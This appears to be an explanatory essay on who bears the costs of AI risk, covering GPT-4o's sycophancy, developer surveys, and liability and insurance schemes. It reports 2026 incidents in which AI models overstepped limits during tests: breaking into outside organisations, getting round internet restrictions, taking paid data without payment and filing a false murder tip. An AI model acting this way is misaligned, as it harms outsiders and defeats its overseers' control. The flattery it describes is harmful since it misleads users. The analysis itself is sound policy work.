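An estimate of risk can also go out of date. Anthropic gave some older models lighter biological safeguards, aimed mainly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. According to a company report quoted by the Florida broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic can no longer give the same assurance about its current models, which can help with complex research, so it has restricted many more biological questions. Those restrictions also block some users who are legitimate scientists.

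### Pleasing users today and harming them later

Users and developers both want many faults fixed. If a model writes code that crashes, the customer complains the same day and may leave. But a model that encourages a user's bad decision may get a good rating for it, and the damage may appear months later, when neither the user nor the developer connects it with the conversation.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran most ChatGPT conversations, and accidentally made it flatter users excessively. The new version also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the reward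 that kept flattery in check.

Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it went with the users' reaction, a decision it later said was wrong. In terms of the inequalities, it had a good measurement of something close to G and almost none of the harm to users.

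The flattery was so obvious that users posted examples of it and OpenAI reacted within days. A milder version might have lasted a long time, since it would have pleased people without looking ridiculous. ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026) reports Anthropic data in which Claude often validated users' views when they asked for personal guidance. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to one company, but the data don't show that Anthropic trained Claude to please people. A model may also learn to flatter from human writing, where agreement is common and polite.

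### How experts and developers rank the risks

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues took rivalry very seriously. They rated the severity of "competitive dynamics", meaning races between companies or states that make unsafe releases more likely, at 3.49 out of 5 on average, the same as dangerous capabilities. They put the chance of a catastrophe from such races by 2030 at 16.6% on present trends and about 7% with practical countermeasures. This drop of about ten percentage points was among the largest for the 24 risks in the study. The experts may think races are fairly easy to restrain, or the drop may be large only because a high estimate has more room to fall.

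Between rounds, the experts saw how the others had voted and why, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 stayed to the end. They rated a risk's severity only if they said they had relevant knowledge, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. This avoids uninformed guesses, but experts may have chosen to study a danger because it already worried them. The researchers also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than proven forecasters do, and that 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The 16.6% figure is therefore better evidence of what worries people in the field than of how often races end in catastrophe.

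The study also offers only loose evidence about the share of harm that developers bear. The researchers attribute developers' own vulnerability to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulators, not to the direct harm that users and the public suffer, and a vulnerability score of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that a developer bears 80% of the harm. The experts also agreed much less about middling scores, reaching consensus on 14% of the cases they rated as moderately vulnerable, compared with 81% of those they rated as extremely vulnerable. They were fairly sure that the public is exposed, but much less sure how exposed developers are.

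While the panel judged companies from outside, Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers for about an hour each. The developers came from different teams, all working on AI agents that customers or staff use directly. Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various risks were to the product. The researchers picked five of the relevant ones at random, and the developer ranked them and explained the order. Each developer also drew a diagram of one risk the team had tried to reduce, showing its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against both.

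The developers gave a risk higher priority when it threatened the product. Fourteen gave weight to how well the agent did its task, 13 to whether users would adopt it, 12 to failures in live use and 11 to the legal consequences of breaking rules. Job losses and the privacy of end users were not among their main concerns, although 14 worried about agents leaking company secrets or personal data. One developer put off dealing with the risk that the agent might exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". Another called regulatory questions "not really my concern".

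Developers had to weigh safeguards against other priorities. Twenty-two of the 35 developers mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, 12 said that safeguards could make the agent less useful, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen said they had limited control over risks from another team's component. Several safeguards were AI systems that checked other AI systems, and 17 developers worried that these would also be unreliable.

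The sample comes only from IBM, and three of the researchers who sorted the answers worked there at the time, though outside colleagues also took part in the analysis. The developers had all worked on reducing risks already, so they probably cared more about the subject than most of their colleagues, which makes the ranking more telling. But IBM's teams were building business tools rather than deciding whether to release a new frontier model, and what people describe in an interview may differ from what they do in the week before a launch.

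European privacy law and the EU's AI Act had led the 11 developers who mentioned legal consequences to give some risks higher priority. In the model's terms, those laws had raised s. This suggests that a harm to strangers can get an engineer's attention once it also becomes a cost to the company.

### Who paid for the incidents of 2026

The best-known harms to outsiders in 2026 came from companies' tests and internal use of models rather than from releases. In July, OpenAI's models left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. This led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines could reach the internet.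 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth organisation, which the earlier search had missed.

In October, Anthropic disclosed several less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two in which Claude obtained data that public bodies provide only for a fee. In another, Claude reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders while carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

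| Incident | Who decided | Who gained | Who was harmed | When they learned of it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | OpenAI, which ran the test | OpenAI, from the test results | Hugging Face | It announced the break-in on July 16; OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21 | Hugging Face, for the first response |
| Break-ins at three organisations, the earliest in April | Anthropic, with Irregular | Anthropic, from the test results | The organisations, one of which had several hundred rows of live data exposed | Anthropic sent notices on July 27 and had reached two of them by July 30 | The organisations, with Anthropic's help on repairs |
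| Break-in at a fourth organisation, January | Anthropic, with the same partner | Anthropic, from the test results | The organisation | Between August and September 9 | The organisation |
| Paid data taken without payment | Anthropic and one of its researchers | Anthropic, which got the data free | A local government and a state agency | By October 9 | The two public bodies, in lost fees |
| False murder tip, July 18 | Anthropic | Anthropic, from the test results | Philadelphia police | October 7 | The police, in staff time |

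The last column assumes that each victim had to investigate what happened and put it right. In its account of the three break-ins, Anthropic mentions joint work on repairs but doesn't mention compensation. Meta's and Google's tests also led to breaches of outside organisations in 2026, and another incident involved Australia's Medicare portal, so the problem wasn't confined to OpenAI and Anthropic.

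None of the people in the fourth column had agreed to take part in a test, and most couldn't have objected because they didn't know about it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the break-ins. The incident at the fourth dated from January and came to light only because Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic took 81 days to tell the police that its AI model had submitted a false homicide tip. The company found the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the department nine days later. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it. But the police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports. Their objection was reasonable, because an unsolved murder leaves a grieving family and the next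 false tip might get past the filter. On the day the story came out, the US government said it was now requiring AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

The third column is more favorable to the public than it looks. Developers run cyber tests to learn what a model can do before outsiders get access to it, and the public benefits from that knowledge. For such a test, S may be far larger than G. But the developers would have learned nearly as much by running the same tests on machines that were properly closed off, so the public gained little from the failure to close them off.

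A commercial motive doesn't explain every lapse, either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in its own tests. Anybody who tests a powerful model can underestimate what it will do. That looks more like the optimism of the careful developers above than a conflict of interest, and a larger s wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

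### What the developers gave up

Both companies then made sacrifices that no court had ordered. Axios reported on August 18 that, for two weeks, OpenAI had paused its latest models' reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. In this kind of training, a model improves by earning rewards for its behaviour. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

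In late September it went further and paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got round internet restrictions in a training run on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government sites during the summer. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

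Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious records. It also paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations after the October cases. This makes the tests safer but less realistic, so Anthropic may learn less about how its models behave on the real internet.

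A company that bore none of the harm would have carried on, so these decisions show that s is above zero, but not that it is large. We can infer from a pause only that its cost, C, was smaller than the harm the company expected to avoid for itself. If the pause lowers the chance of harm by d, then C < d · s · H, so s must be greater than C/(d · H).

Suppose a two-week pause costs OpenAI $400 million, and H is again $500 billion. If the company thinks the pause cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, the expected harm falls by $5 billion, and s has to be more than 8% for the pause to be worth its cost. If it thinks the chance falls only to 1.8%, the expected harm falls by $1 billion, and s has to be more than 40%. OpenAI hasn't published what it thought the pauses would cost or how much danger they would remove, so a two-week pause doesn't show whether the company bears a small part of the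 harm or a good deal of it.

When a harm is small, the developer can lose more than the victim. If a victim spends $10 million on repairs and the developer loses $100 million through a pause, the developer has lost ten times as much. So an expensive reaction to a break-in at one company doesn't show that the developer would bear a tenth of a $500 billion disaster.

Developers also protected themselves by bearing some of these costs. An agent that ignores its restrictions during training may damage the company's own systems first. A model that exceeds its authority is also a poor product, because a customer who asks it to tidy a folder doesn't want it to change the payroll. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra cost it less than it would have if the company had nothing else new to offer. The public may well be safer without GPT-6.1 Astra, but in this case its interests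 coincided with those of customers.

### How far reputation explains it

Concern for reputation is an obvious explanation for the pauses, since they followed months of bad headlines. Companies do react quickly to angry customers. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised after a backlash over silent downgrades involving its model Fable 5 and admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). The downgrades affected paying users who could see the effect and complain.

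Concern for reputation explains the events of July less clearly. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations a week before it told the public about the break-ins. The organisations it later reached hadn't noticed anything, and no newspaper was asking about Claude. But Anthropic had just watched OpenAI go through the Hugging Face affair, and it could reasonably expect worse treatment if someone else found its own incidents first. Its account also lists several differences from OpenAI's incidents, including that Anthropic's models hadn't broken out of a closed environment. A company might point that out to protect its reputation or simply to be accurate.

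Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks Anthropic's caution was partly marketing from the start. When the company weakened its safety policy in February, she said it was dropping a "veneer of safety". If she's right, s will fall whenever customers stop paying extra for a careful supplier. The halted evaluations are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, because they came five months after the policy change and slowed Anthropic down. They have no bearing on her other complaint, that the company worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary harm. The false murder tip, which went unnoticed at Anthropic for ten weeks, is an example of ordinary harm.

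Conscience may also have played a part. Someone who would be horrified to injure a stranger acts as if s were higher than its value in a financial calculation. We can't tell from the pauses how much conscience mattered, because fear of lawsuits, new laws or angry customers would lead to the same decision. A better test would be a case in which a developer gave up a lot of money to prevent a harm that outsiders couldn't have traced to it, but outsiders would rarely hear of such a case.

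Reputation is a safeguard with the same weakness. If a harm costs its victims $10 million, and the developer would lose $5 million in business if people traced the harm to its model, then s is 50% if they always trace it and 5% if they trace it one time in ten. When even the victims miss a break-in, the chance of tracing it depends mostly on whether the developer looks and whether it then tells anyone. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million records and published its results. If it had never looked, it would have had better press in 2026, and at least two of the organisations might still not know that anyone had been in their systems.

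## Can liability and insurance put the risk on those who decide?

A court can order a developer to pay for a harm even if the developer's customers don't care about it. If victims always sued, won and collected their whole loss, the developer's share of the harm, s, would be 100%. A company interested only in money would then count a stranger's loss as much as its own.

The risky model described earlier would gain its developer $2 billion (G) but has a 2% chance (p) of causing $500 billion in harm (H). Under full liability, a developer worth $1,300 billion would expect to pay $10 billion in damages if it released the model, so it holds the model back. Full liability also weakens the pressure of a race. If a different model with the same risk would earn $12 billion, the developer would still gain by releasing it. But if three more months of testing would halve the risk, the developer would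 save an expected $5 billion in damages, so it would run the tests even if the delay lost it $1.5 billion to a competitor.

### What the victim has to prove

Under negligence, the most general rule, a developer pays only if it was careless. American judges sometimes apply a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would have prevented. If the three months of testing cost $0.3 billion and prevent $5 billion in expected harm, skipping them is negligent. But a developer that ran every sensible test and caused the disaster anyway would owe nothing, so the victims bear the remaining risk.

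Strict liability moves that risk to the developer, which pays whether or not it was careless. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger owner, who has to pay if the tiger hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took.

Product liability requires a defect. In the United States, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a manufacturing flaw, however careful the company was. But courts often judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to a negligence test. A model's dangerous behaviour will usually look like a design defect, since every customer gets the same weights.

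| Rule | What the victim must show | Who bears harm that reasonable care would not have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the harm | Victim |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm | Developer for a manufacturing flaw, often the victim for a design |
| Strict liability | The model caused the harm | Developer |

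### When full liability stops a useful model

Full liability would also stop the developer from releasing the valuable model, which is worth a total of $15 billion to people (S) and has an expected harm of $10 billion. The developer would still refuse if its own gain rose from $0.5 billion to $5 billion.

The developer has to pay for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefit. A subsidy of a little over $5 billion would solve the problem, if officials could tell this model from the risky one.

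Kahn mentions further drawbacks of strict liability, including that it could curtail open-source development and lead AI companies to enter their customers' businesses. Both are plausible. A developer that must pay for any harm strangers cause with its weights has a strong reason not to publish them. And if it must pay when a hospital misuses a letter-sorting model, it may prefer to run the sorting service itself to control how people use the model.

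In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. A court deciding what was reasonable can consider the patients a model helped as well as the people it harmed.

He also thinks product liability is too narrow, and finds limits to its scope in four cases: storing and transmitting a model's weights, open release, private access, and use inside the developer's own company. American product liability mainly covers businesses that sell or distribute products. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI hadn't sold the test to anyone. If a thief copied the weights from a badly guarded server, there would be no sale either. A negligence claim doesn't require a sale, because carelessness in running a test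 or guarding a server can be enough.

Negligence law also has gaps. Courts often refuse claims for purely financial or emotional harm, and the victim has to find out what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan wants judges to make two changes.

- Developers should owe a duty of care for economic and emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing.
- If a model behaves in a way that resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of what people may legitimately expect of it, the victim should be able to go before a jury without further proof of carelessness.

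With the second change, Hugging Face could point to the break-in itself without having to find out which setting in OpenAI's test environment was wrong. That would help outsiders a lot, because the developer holds nearly all the records.

Ramakrishnan's most worrying point is that, under every one of these rules, developers who may have to pay for a risk have a reason not to investigate or disclose it. Each break-in that Anthropic found in its own records in 2026 gave somebody a possible claim against Anthropic, and a company that never looked would have avoided most of those claims. Ramakrishnan concludes that damages after the event aren't enough, and that government or neutral experts must check developers' work beforehand.

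### Should the developer or the professional user pay?

Often a professional stands between the AI model and the person harmed. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built an economic model of an expert, such as a doctor, who consults an AI system before choosing between a safe option and a risky one. The system either gives correct advice or hallucinates, in which case its advice is no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice. The AI company can spend money on accuracy, but the expert can't see how much.

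In an invented example of this trade-off, a surgeon earns $10,000 from an operation that would cause $100,000 of harm to one patient in five. The AI system is reliable 80% of the time. If it recommends operating, there is a 13.5% chance that it was hallucinating and a 2.7% chance that the operation will harm the patient. A check costs $1,000 and, for simplicity, always exposes a hallucination, in which case the surgeon doesn't operate. The check prevents an expected $2,700 of harm and costs the surgeon $1,000 plus an expected $1,350 in lost fees, so its net benefit is about $350.

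A surgeon who has to pay for harm checks the AI system's output. If the AI company pays instead, she skips the check unless she worries about her reputation or her patient. But the company then has a financial reason to make its system more accurate, which it lacks if the surgeon pays for everything.

De Chiara and her coauthors find that the expert should be liable only if liability makes the expert check and the checking is critical. Once the AI system is good enough, checking is no longer worth its cost, and the AI company should be liable instead. In the example, at 95% reliability, a check by the surgeon prevents about $640 of expected harm but costs more than $1,300. Liability might therefore have to move from hospitals to developers as models improve.

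In the model, a better AI system can make things worse if experts stop checking its work while checks are still worthwhile. The developer may also spend less on preventing errors if experts become better at spotting them. A court could make the developer pay only when the expert had checked, but it would need proof of the check. A record that a nurse clicked "reviewed" on 300 letters wouldn't be enough, because she may not have read any of them.

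### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software and AI systems as products. De Chiara and colleagues explain that the injured person doesn't have to prove fault. She must still prove a defect and its link to the harm, though a court may presume these if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A company can't exclude this liability by contract.

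The directive also ties liability to control. A manufacturer normally isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale, but it can be if the defect came from an update it controlled. The man with the numb legs might therefore have a claim against the developer that replaced the hospital's model with a cheaper one, even though he never dealt with the developer.

The directive limits liability in several ways. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or private data. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Unless a country decides otherwise, a manufacturer also isn't liable if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, and AI developers may often use this defence.

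In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier for a wider range of harms. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend mostly on national law.

The United States has no general federal law on who pays for harm from AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects. A Rhode Island bill from the same year proposed strict liability for harm to people who weren't using the model, if the model's act would be wrongful had a human done it. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

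American courts have had few chances to decide the matter. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and accepted that the app could be a product, at least for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the case. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California over his suicide. It is also unclear whether Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers text that a model writes.

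### Companies that can't pay

None of these rules deters a company much if the damages would be far more than it owns. If a start-up worth $20 billion releases the risky model, a court can take at most $20 billion from it. The start-up expects to lose 2% of that, or $0.4 billion, and to gain $2 billion, so it releases the model. If the disaster happens, its victims recover at most $20 billion of their $500 billion in losses, or 4%. Any developer worth less than $100 billion would make the same choice.

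In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay the damages a court could award. Such companies take too many risks and too little care, and raising the damages doesn't change this, because they couldn't have paid the lower amount either.

Shavell also found that negligence reduces the problem more than strict liability does. Suppose the start-up can halve the risk with tests that cost $0.3 billion. Under strict liability, the tests lower its expected loss from $0.4 billion to $0.2 billion. That saves less than the tests cost, so it skips them. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the tests save it the whole $0.4 billion and it runs them. This advantage depends on courts knowing which tests a careful company would have run.

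Even if a company is very rich, its owners can lose no more than the value of their shares, which limits how much liability can deter them. Compensation for victims has a different limit, which is the money available to pay them.

Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the close of their first day of trading in November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The company had far less cash. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, and *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports a private sale of another $26 billion. Together, these amounts come to nearly $240 billion, before subtracting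 fees, spending since June and any proceeds that went to existing shareholders.

Other people have claims on this money too. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports $895.4 billion in computing commitments, of which about $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of September 30. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $240 billion after a $500 billion disaster, and its suppliers had valid claims for another $300 billion. If the victims and suppliers ranked equally as creditors, each would get 30 cents on the dollar. The victims would receive $150 billion and lose the other $350 billion.

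The share value might not cover the gap, because Anthropic would probably be worth much less than $1.3 trillion after such a disaster. A court could give victims shares in a reorganised company, and those might be worth a lot if Claude kept selling. But the owners have a lot to lose even if victims get little. A 2% chance of losing the whole $1.3 trillion is an expected loss of $26 billion, more than the $10 billion of expected harm. So Anthropic may have enough at stake to be careful and still be unable to compensate everyone it injured.

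Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also told them that the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for what autonomous agents do, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It called the law unsettled on whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. Under American law, that classification can determine which liability rule applies.

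### The bankruptcy of Character.ai

Character Technologies, the company that Garcia sued, runs Character.ai, where people chat with invented or imitated characters. It was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In August 2024, two months before the lawsuit, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders in a deal that the press put at $2.7 billion. Much of that money reportedly went to buying out investors.

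The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It reported assets and liabilities of between $50 million and $100 million each. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* attributes the company's monthly losses of $8–9 million to computing and staff costs. So the company might have failed even without the lawsuits, and its bankruptcy doesn't prove that it took less care because it had little to lose.

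On December 2 the company announced the winners of an auction. Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, is to get the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values that bid at over $32 million, but CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* found that only $24.7 million of it is cash. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The $24.7 million and Disney's $20 million add up to $44.7 million, which would cover about five months of the company's losses.

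The sales still needed a judge's approval at a hearing on December 7. Attorneys general who opposed the sales had asked for a week's delay, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026).

In January, Character.ai and Google agreed to settle five lawsuits by families. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German article relaying Reuters, reports that these settlements were neither final nor paid when the company went bankrupt. The families may now have to share the company's remaining assets with other creditors, and states including Kentucky and Pennsylvania have also sued it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. If $30 million remained for $90 million of ordinary claims, a family with a $3 million claim would get $1 million. The bankruptcy doesn't automatically end the families' claims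 against Google, which can pay.

Buyers in such sales usually ask the court to free them from the seller's old debts. If the judge agrees, Smirks and Pangs will decide what the chatbots may say, while the families' claims will stay with a company that owns little except the sale proceeds.

### When an insurer makes a company more careful

Compulsory insurance could give a small company the same reasons to be careful as a large one. If the law required the start-up worth $20 billion to insure against the whole $500 billion harm, an insurer that charged exactly the expected loss would ask for $10 billion, or $5 billion if the start-up ran its tests first. With a model that would earn it $12 billion, the start-up would run the tests, because they cost $0.3 billion and would save it $5 billion in premiums. It would not release the original risky model, which earns only $2 billion, because either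 premium would be more than the model earns.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the start-up ran the tests properly. If it can't, the insurer charges $10 billion either way, and the start-up skips the tests. The insurance then spreads the loss among more people without making it less likely. A company that could have paid its victims itself may become more careless once it is insured, which economists call moral hazard.

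The start-up wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because it would pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.4 billion. Most of the benefit would go to the victims.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judges insurance by whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a company, charge it less for good practice, refuse to cover it, make it bear the first part of any loss, and pay for safety research. They have done these things in some industries, but in others they have underpriced the risk to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information.

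Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for rare catastrophes outside a company's dealings with its customers, because the market does little there to make companies careful. He recommends that governments require the few leading developers to insure against the disasters that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that the developers own together. He thinks this is unlikely to happen without a legal requirement. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which gives him an interest in the conclusion, though he says the company didn't fund the research. The argument for a single insurer is reasonable, since developers couldn't then shop around for one that asked fewer questions.

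He would bar developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. By October 2025, OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. A captive can help a company put money aside, but it gives no outsider a financial reason to inspect the company's safeguards.

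### Exclusions and losses that come all at once

OpenAI considered insuring itself because insurers would sell it so little cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, drawing on the same report, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at about $300 million. That is a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a single settlement, partly from its own funds, and 0.06% of the $500 billion in the example.

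Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, held roughly $700 billion in capital worldwide in 2025, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and all the other risks they insure.

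Companies that merely use AI may lose cover too. National Law Review reports that insurers are drafting broad AI exclusions while starting to sell separate AI policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A hospital whose general policy contains one may have to buy extra cover or pay for a model's mistake out of its own funds. Cyber insurance developed in much the same way, so the exclusions could be an early stage of a working market, but they could also remain for the largest losses.

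AI is especially difficult to insure because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance per year of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay out $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover every claim in all but about one year in 600.

Now suppose all the hospitals use one model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes it fail everywhere. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but it owes nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. With $200 million, it could pay 2% of the claims. Signing up more hospitals makes the insurer safer only if their failures are independent.

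### What nuclear power did

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, when companies wouldn't build nuclear power stations if an accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability and had the government cover part of the loss. Reactor owners later took over the government's part.

A nuclear power station's owner now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that, and Congress has to decide whether to provide more money.

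The shared pool has never had to pay, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million. The industry then set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and the owners' mutual insurer uses the results to set premiums. Nuclear companies do watch one another, but fear of public anger and new laws after the accident may have mattered as much as the pool.

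The drawback is the limit on liability, since a $500 billion disaster would exhaust the $16 billion and leave 97% of the loss uncovered. Capping a rich company's liability at $20 billion also has much the same effect on deterrence as the company being worth only $20 billion. In either case, it would release the risky model. But removing the limit wouldn't give the company the money to cover the rest of the loss. Japan set no limit, and after the Fukushima accident of 2011 the plant's owner needed enormous state support to pay the victims.

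The nuclear precedent is also hard to apply to AI. The United States has fewer than 100 reactors, they can't move, and none may run without a government licence, whereas AI models can be copied and someone would have to find every copy.

### Making competitors share the bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a pool for AI without the nuclear industry's fixed limit. If a leading developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from factors such as computing power, model size and revenue. Friedman took the idea from American state funds through which insurance companies cover the customers of a failed insurer.

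If the start-up worth $20 billion caused the $500 billion harm, its competitors would owe $480 billion. If the chance of that harm were 2%, the release would cost them an expected $9.6 billion. They would therefore have a strong reason to inspect the start-up's work, share safety tools with it or press it to wait. It would even make sense for them to pay the start-up to hold the model back, because the start-up expects to gain only $1.6 billion from the release after its own liability.

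That last possibility could backfire if small companies began building dangerous models to collect such payments. Competitors would also need access to one another's test results, and they might use that access to slow down a rival whose model was safe. Friedman expects antitrust law to allow genuine safety agreements but suggests writing an exemption into the statute.

He also considers whether developers would take more risks if others had to pay for the harm. His main answer is that the company responsible should have to spend all its own assets before others pay. He admits that this could destroy a developer that was close to an important safety discovery, and offers alternatives such as making the company repay its competitors over time. His formula for each company's share seems a weaker part of the plan, because computing power and revenue measure a company's size much better than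 its care. A developer that improved its safeguards might see no change in its share.

Friedman acknowledges that the plan also needs courts to hold developers liable. A disaster large enough to bankrupt one AI company would probably drive down the value of the others just as their bills for the $480 billion arrived.

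## What if the risk cannot be transferred or compensated?

If a model's mistake burns down a warehouse, the developer can pay for a new one, and the owner may end up about as well off as before. A non-transferable risk, by contrast, is a risk of harm that no contract, damages or insurance can shift from the people who suffer it. Death is the clearest example. Others are an irreversible loss that a whole society shares, and a catastrophe that leaves no court to order payment or insurer to make it. Each causes problems for a different part of the theories of bargaining and liability.

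### What money can't repair

A court can't compensate a person who has died, though it can order the developer to pay the family. Damages can still deter the developer if they are high enough. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, that adds up to $10 million to prevent one death. Courts tend to award less. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, explains that this is largely because American damages leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it.

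People can bargain over a risk of death only before they know whether it will kill them. Roofers accept higher pay for a small risk of falling, and a developer could in principle buy people's permission to expose them to a small risk. But in Grossman and Hart's theory, the parties bargain again once the situation becomes clear, and someone who has learned that a model is going to kill him won't sell his permission at any price.

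Suppose a small group uses a model to take permanent control of a country. Paying the citizens would not restore their elections, and the money would probably come from their own country. Insurance wouldn't help either, because it relies on people who escaped a loss to pay those who didn't, and this loss would fall on the whole country. Nor could the risk be settled by contract beforehand, because no citizen can sign away the freedom of the others, and people who aren't born yet can't take part in the agreement.

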